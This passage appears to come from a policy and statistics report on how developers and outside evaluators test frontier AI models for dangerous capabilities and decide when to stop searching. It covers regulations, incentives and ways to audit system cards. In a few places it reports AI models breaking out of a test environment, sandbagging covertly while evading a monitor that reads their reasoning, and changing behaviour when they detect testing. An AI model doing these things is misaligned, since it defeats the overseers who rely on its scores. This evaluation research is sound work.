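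Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to giving an outside team ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, neither promise lets the outsiders decide when a capability test ends.

**Rewards for finding a missed capability.** Software companies already pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws, and Anthropic lists bounties among its protections against jailbreaks. A developer could also reward anyone who brings out a capability that the developer has reported absent. The search would then continue for as long as people thought it worthwhile, without anyone having to decide when to end it.

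How long outsiders keep searching depends on the prize. Someone who must spend $20,000 on a search and sees a 5% chance of success needs a prize of more than $400,000 to expect a profit, so an unclaimed $10,000 prize is weak evidence that the capability is absent. But a developer that is 99% sure of its absence expects to pay out at most $4,000 on a $400,000 prize, apart from the cost of running the scheme. If it refuses to offer one, outsiders may reasonably doubt that it is so sure.

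A public reward usually starts after release, which is too late for a model that people can download. It would also be reckless to invite strangers to find out how well a model can help make biological weapons. For those tests, the developer would have to limit the reward to vetted researchers, give them a secure copy of the model without its safeguards, and let someone else judge their claims. Rewards are easier to run for hacking, where participants can attack a practice system and show whether the attack worked. Rewards work best as a check on a negative result that a panel has already accepted.

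### What the rules require of developers

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to regulating how hard developers must search. The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these developers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

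Besides requiring developers to match attackers' elicitation, the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires them to give evaluation teams enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. This support helps counter the habit of checking only successes. The chapter also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation.

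Testers must also have enough time, and the European Commission's example is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Two people working full time for 20 days put in 320 hours, the same as the minimum in the earlier example of a cyber plan, but they could spend all of it on one poor scaffold. The chapter doesn't set a number of attempts, an acceptable error rate or a condition for ending the search.

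Developers that follow the chapter must also have independent outsiders test the model, with adequate access, information and time. They may skip this if the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one they have already assessed. The developer decides this partly from quick benchmarks that show the new model is no more capable, so a weak quick test could also lead it to skip outside testing. A developer may also go without outsiders if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

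Some of the chapter's most useful provisions apply after the developer has stopped testing. The developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if better testing methods seriously undermine the original assessment. Outsiders can therefore continue a search that the developer ended, though by then the public is already using the model.

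American state laws rely more on disclosure. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that the law aims to increase transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also report how they assessed its risks and whether they used third parties.

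Under SB 53, a developer that wrote a stopping rule into its framework would have a legal duty to follow it, but the law doesn't require such a rule. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer could satisfy the law with a framework that promises almost nothing. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of the framework, so a developer under pressure to release could remove a stopping rule just when it mattered.

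ARI presented New York's RAISE Act as a better model because the bill required reasonable safety protocols, but New York then amended the act to resemble California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Large developers must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part, but they don't have to involve any. MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* that the final version dropped the third-party audit included in earlier drafts. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, doesn't set a stopping rule either.

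Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own stopping rule, but probably can't object if the developer has none.

### Outsiders have less time and access

A developer can object that outsiders know its model less well than its own staff do and have less time to learn about it. The early embedded assessments support this. One METR employee worked about 120 hours over three weeks at Anthropic, well under half of the 320 in the example plan. Charnock and colleagues point out that few organizations are qualified to do this work, and that embedding staff with developers may take those staff away from testing models before release. Outside evaluators therefore have their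 own reasons to stop early, even if they don't care about the result.

The objection is strong against replacing the developer's testers with outsiders, but much weaker against letting outsiders decide when those testers have done enough. The developer's staff know the model best, so they can build the scaffolds and run the attempts. The panel needs the registered plan, the complete logs, a sample of transcripts and enough computing power to repeat a few attempts. Reading a log takes far less time than producing it. METR's work at Anthropic also suggests that one outsider with good access can find things the staff have overlooked, though that outsider was looking for gaps in monitoring rather than a dangerous capability.

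If the developer leaves pilot runs out of the logs it gives the panel, the panel may approve a negative result on false grounds. Direct access to the systems that record every run would make such omissions harder, which is a good reason to put at least one panel member inside the company. Developers may refuse this access to protect trade secrets. To address this, Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, supervised work and limits on what assessors can take away, and note that bank inspectors already work under similar restrictions.

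### Outsiders may want the company's business

An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to settle quickly for a negative result. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors disclose conflicts of interest, rotate, and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed or at one of its competitors. They also rule out payments that depend on the findings. These rules are sensible, but when plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, false reporting was widespread despite a limit on repeat audits and the threat of losing certification.

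Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer could reduce false negatives even if no evaluator became more careful. Suppose three qualified evaluators miss a real capability 20%, 30% and 55% of the time. A developer that wants a negative result and knows which evaluator misses most often will hire the third, and get a false negative on 55% of dangerous models. If a central body picks one of the three at random, the average falls to 35%. The small number of qualified evaluators makes it hard to exclude everyone who has worked with a developer, but random selection still works with only three.

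Central payment needs a source of money that the developer can't cut off. New York's RAISE Act is a partial precedent because, according to MultiState, it charges large developers to fund oversight. A similar charge could pay for tests at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of a proper search.

### Outsiders may want an alarming result

Some evaluators gain from finding danger. An alarming discovery can bring a research group publicity and donations or help a security firm win customers, and bounty hunters are paid only if they succeed. Unlike a developer who is too quick to accept failures, these evaluators may be too quick to accept successes.

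Adding evaluators makes a false alarm more likely. If five teams each have an independent 5% chance of raising one, at least one team will do so 23% of the time. A false alarm can delay a useful model or burden its users with filters they don't need. It also makes people less likely to believe the next warning.

A false alarm is easier to check than a false negative because whoever claims a success can show it. The panel can read the transcript, look for cheating and ask for new attempts with the same method on the official version of the model. A claim that nobody can reproduce should prompt more testing, but it shouldn't count as proof of the capability. The same standard has to apply to the developer's own successes, or the developer could dismiss them as irreproducible.

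Excluding every evaluator who hopes to find a capability would be a mistake, because these evaluators are the most willing to keep looking after the developer would like to stop. They can search alongside the developer's staff, as long as neither group can end the test. That decision should belong to panel members who receive the same fee whatever the result.

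## Checking a finished report for signs of early stopping

Most people who rely on a negative result see only the safety report that the developer published, not the test plan, the logs or a panel's deliberations. A careful reader can often tell from the report that the testers searched too little, and occasionally that they stopped because of the results, but almost never whether they stopped because they stood to gain.

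### What 20 failures can rule out

Suppose a developer tries its model on 20 comparable hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, sees no successes, and reports that the capability is absent. If the model solves each task with probability *p*, it fails all 20 with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 13.9%, so 13.9% is the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate. The result doesn't rule out a 10% success rate, because a model at 10% would fail all 20 tasks 12% of the time.

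An attacker who can retry may have a high chance of breaking in even if each attempt succeeds only 13.9% of the time. If attempts are independent, ten tries at one task would succeed at least once 78% of the time (1 − 0.861¹⁰). The 20 failures are what we would expect from a model that never breaks in, but they are also consistent with one that usually breaks in within ten tries. The 78% is an upper limit, and a model that makes the same mistake every time would gain little from trying again.

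If the 20 tasks are not comparable, 13.9% is still an upper limit on the average success rate, but not on the rate for any one task. A model that solves one task nine times out of ten and never solves the others will fail all 20 in one test out of ten.

The developer could have made a much stronger claim by running ten attempts per task. After 200 failures, the upper limit on the success rate would be 1.5%, and the chance of at least one success in ten further tries would be at most 14%. AISI paid about $10 on average for a long run at a short hacking puzzle, so at that price the extra 180 attempts would have cost about $1,800.

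The same arithmetic works on real reports. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a test in which the model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 20% success rate. The model succeeded in four of 30 trials, which Anthropic called below the threshold but close to it. However, a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed four times or fewer in 26% of such tests. Rejecting a 20% rate at the 5% level would have required two or fewer successes in 30 trials. Anthropic had other evidence for its verdict, so this doesn't show that the verdict was wrong.

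### Seven signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign in the report | What it suggests | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scores still rise at the largest budget | A bigger budget would have raised the score | Whether the score would have reached the threshold |
| One attempt per task | The testers could miss anything the model does only sometimes | That the average is the wrong measure, since some attackers get only one try |
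| Missing tools | The model had less to work with than an attacker would give it | That the omission was careless, since some tools are dangerous to allow |
| Bugs fixed only after high scores | Faults may remain among the failures | How many there are |
| Runs left out | The report may omit successes | That it does, since a crashed run is a fair exclusion |
| Thresholds changed or dropped | The developer may have made a negative result easier to get | That the old threshold was better, since tests wear out |
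| Outsiders scored higher | The developer missed something that others could find | How much of the gap comes from different scoring |

Higher scores obtained by outsiders are the best of these signs, because they show what the model could do when tested with someone else's methods. The other signs show only where the report might contain a false negative.

### When outsiders score higher

The best-known audit of developers' reports is *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. It compares scores on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, where 0 means no improvement on a poor starting solution and 1 matches a human expert. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from an older model that Stein-Perlman calls Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. The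 difference between the two testers' scores for the older model (0.30) was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models (0.03).

In its system card, Anthropic confirms its side of the comparison, reporting an average of 0.2386 on a modified set of four tasks, which it describes as well below human performance. Anthropic says "internal infrastructural differences" kept its scores from being directly comparable with METR's, and that it hoped to reduce those differences later. Stein-Perlman suspected weaker elicitation, but had admitted in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, to not having investigated how METR arrived at its figure.

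That gap in the audit matters, because a change in scoring can produce an even bigger difference. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in its 9 May version, gives 0.73 and explains that Google corrected the result using METR's methodology. METR's method gives an agent 32 hours per task, which it can divide into many shorter runs, and on most tasks counts the best one. If Anthropic reported the average run and METR the best of many, scoring could account for much of the difference between 0.21 and 0.51. Anthropic's card doesn't contain enough detail to settle this.

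Google corrected the score but not the argument based on it. In the same card, Google still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, which fits the old score, and still describes it as far from matching humans. Google used the poor median score on RE-Bench to conclude that the model probably couldn't speed up AI research dramatically. The median may well have stayed poor, but a company that uses a model for research can run it many times and keep the best result, so the best run is more relevant to the threshold.

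Meta's case is worse. Meta concluded from low scores on its own buffer-overflow benchmark that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking and defense. Other researchers then let GPT-4 Turbo use tools and reason in writing before it acted, and its score eventually rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman complained in an earlier post that Meta listed the lack of tools and written reasoning as a limitation when it published its next set of tests, then used the same method again. Stein-Perlman didn't think the model was dangerous, but thought Meta had no good reason to say it wasn't.

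These examples show that developers' reports can badly understate their models' capabilities, but not how often this happens. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked and says nobody could do a systematic analysis with public information.

### What an average conceals

Stein-Perlman also objects that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. A reader should check what "one attempt" means, because a developer may run a task many times and report the average. For example, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 attempts at 42 hard software tasks. It solved 9.65 of them on average, or 23%, which was below Anthropic's 50% threshold.

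That average could come from two very different models. One might solve the same ten or so tasks every time and never solve the rest, so ten tries would leave its score at about 23%. Another might have a 23% chance at every task and would solve 93% of them at least once in ten tries. A reader who has only the average can't tell which model is closer to the truth, though Anthropic's staff could tell from their logs. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if one attempt in ten succeeded, reasoning that a model that succeeds even that rarely can probably be improved easily.

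The average score is arguably the right measure for research work, because the threshold Anthropic was testing concerned replacing a junior researcher, and a company that wants to do that needs a model that works most of the time. For hacking, one success in many tries is the better measure, because an attacker can often tell which attempt worked. Anthropic counted hacking puzzles that way, with up to 30 attempts each.

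### Tools, missing tasks and unfinished repairs

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on LabBench, a set of biology questions, without search or bioinformatics tools. Letting the model think for longer improved its score on only one part, ProtocolQA. A reader looking for scores that still rise with a bigger budget would flag only that part, but the flat scores on the others could mean either that the model had reached its limit or that it needed the missing tools.

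Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold a tool. Google barred its agents from the internet for security reasons, and OpenAI's models have since broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. To keep the agents offline, Google dropped two of RE-Bench's seven tasks and five of the 81 puzzles in an older hacking test. It disclosed both omissions, so readers know that the seven omitted tasks provide no evidence either way. Google describes 50 challenges in its newer hacking benchmark, but its results cover only 48 (8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard). The difference may be only a slip, and two tasks wouldn't change the verdict. Adding up the denominators is still worthwhile, because it takes only a minute and two missing tasks could matter a great deal in a smaller test.

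A report's explanations of failures can help show whether testing stopped early. Anthropic writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to underperform in its simulated networks by "prematurely concluding tasks after partial data extraction". A scaffold can often fix that, for example by checking whether the model has copied all the data before letting it finish. If a report describes a failure that looks easy to fix and doesn't mention an attempt to fix it, the testers probably stopped too early.

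People tend to check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, so a reader should also look at how the developer examined failures. Google's staff looked at the best, median and worst runs on RE-Bench. In the hacking tests they examined at least one successful attempt for each environment, or a failed attempt if there were no successes. This is fairly even-handed, because a success shows that the environment works, so a fault that blocks every attempt can only be in an environment with no successes. But if a tool crashes in a fifth of the attempts, there is an 80% chance that a single transcript chosen at random won't show the problem. Anthropic says it reviewed some transcripts from one set of hacking puzzles for both false successes and false failures, but doesn't say how many.

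If a crashed tool had caused five of the 20 failures in the invented report, only 15 attempts would count, and the upper limit on the success rate would rise from 13.9% to 18.1%. The chance of at least one success in ten tries could then be as high as 86%. If the developer had instead left out one real success from a pilot run, the limit would be 20.7%, and the claim that the capability was absent would be false.

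A reader has to compare a report with the developer's previous one to see whether a threshold has changed. In the Claude 3.7 card, Anthropic called LabBench saturated, meaning models scored too high for it to be informative, and no longer considered it a valid way to rule out the dangerous level. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic didn't mention this in its report on its next models, the Claude 4 family, and said only that they were below the threshold. Anthropic may have had a reason to trust the test again, but readers of the later report wouldn't have known there was anything to explain.

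### Why the signs don't reveal a motive

Haste, thrift or ignorance can produce every sign in the table just as easily as a desire to gain from the result. AISI doesn't profit when OpenAI releases a model, yet it ran short of time while examining how well people could monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra. It couldn't finish the tests in which Astra works as an agent, and according to OpenAI's system card, the limited time reduced the depth of the analysis. Even several signs in one report don't establish a motive, because one rushed week can produce all of them.

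If anything, Google's recalculation went against its own interest. It raised the model's score nearly fivefold, which made a negative result harder for Google to argue, and Google published the correction itself.

Occasionally a reader can see that the results decided when testing stopped. Anthropic didn't run its hardest hacking tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model hadn't done well enough on the medium ones, solving four of 13, after solving 13 of 23 easy tasks. Anthropic's rule was to run the hard tasks if the model succeeded on medium tasks in three categories, including networks and attacks on vulnerable programs, or if experts judged it a significant help to unsophisticated attackers. This is optional stopping, but it is openly described and has a legitimate reason, since a model that fails medium tasks will usually fail harder ones. However, a fault or a poor scaffold in the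 medium tests can also keep the hard tests from being run.

Anyone who finds these signs will get further by asking the developer for the missing attempts than by alleging bad faith. The developer can keep denying a motive, but if asked for nine more attempts per task, it has to either run them or decline.

### Comparing reports with a standard

Readers can also check a report against STREAM, a standard that lists what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological test. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met, in full or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation, a sample question, and a statement of what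 results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The criteria that nobody met matter most for judging when a test ended. Readers need the elicitation details to compare the testers' search with an attacker's. They also need to know what would have changed the verdict, so they can tell whether the testers stopped before reaching that point or would have drawn the same conclusion from any result.

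The reports met fewer criteria on individual tests than the combined total suggests. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, and 8 of 22 for another biology test. On their best tests, the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also show how a reader can use outside sources to fill gaps in a report. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six biology and chemistry tests. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI's o3 report used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model must pick out every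 correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the apparent lack of progress probably came from the format.

The comparison has limits. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded the reports against STREAM, a standard they helped to write and that didn't exist when the developers wrote their reports. Two of them assessed most tests independently, all three discussed the disagreements, and they invited the companies to object before they settled the grades. The comparison covered only one kind of test in one area of risk. A missing detail also doesn't prove that the search was weak. Developers may leave out their methods because the details could help attackers or competitors, and Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show these methods to an independent outsider who can vouch for them publicly.

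### What developers disclose in late 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, improves on the 2025 reports in some of these respects. For its tests of whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI gives numerical thresholds and explains how it set them. Safety training makes Astra refuse some questions it may be able to answer, so OpenAI reports both the measured score and a score that counts every refusal as a success. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the threshold of 80%. On ProtocolQA, it raised the score from 41% to 45%, still below the threshold of 54%.

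OpenAI also replaced two of the three tests it had used for the higher biological threshold, which covers help in designing new threats. It published the old tests' results one last time and said it expected to change the methods and thresholds of the new ones. None of the current tests put Astra above the higher biological threshold. Publishing old and new results together is the right way to change a test, since readers can check whether the change made a negative result easier to get. OpenAI also keeps a dated list of corrections. For example, it revised some of Astra's health scores 19 days after release because of a misconfigured test.

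OpenAI discloses less about how hard it searched. In its general passage on elicitation, it says that it tried a variety of methods, including scaffolds and prompts where relevant, and that the results are a lower bound, but it doesn't give the number of methods, staff hours or tokens. It did report the number of subagents and the hours for Astra's attack on a hardened browser, so a reader can judge the effort behind that success much better than the effort behind most of the failures.

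A low score can also come from sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a program that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags on its own, but a reader couldn't tell a sandbagged score from one caused by a weak model or a weak search.

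Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from its behavior audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 recognized that it was being tested and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. These audits test behavior rather than capability, but the same uncertainty would apply to a capability score.

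Some verdicts now rest largely on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model falls short of the threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons. Its summary explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the threshold. Naming the weaknesses helps because an outsider could refute the verdict by getting the model past them. But if Anthropic stopped testing Mythos too early, the mistake could carry over to Opus, so a reader has to check how thoroughly Anthropic looked for the capability in both models.

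Other conclusions rest partly on surveys, where there are no attempts to count. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR doubted the survey evidence, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR wrote one version of its review for the report as it stood on 27 April 2026 and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. A published report may still be open to correction, so a precise objection is worth sending to the developer.
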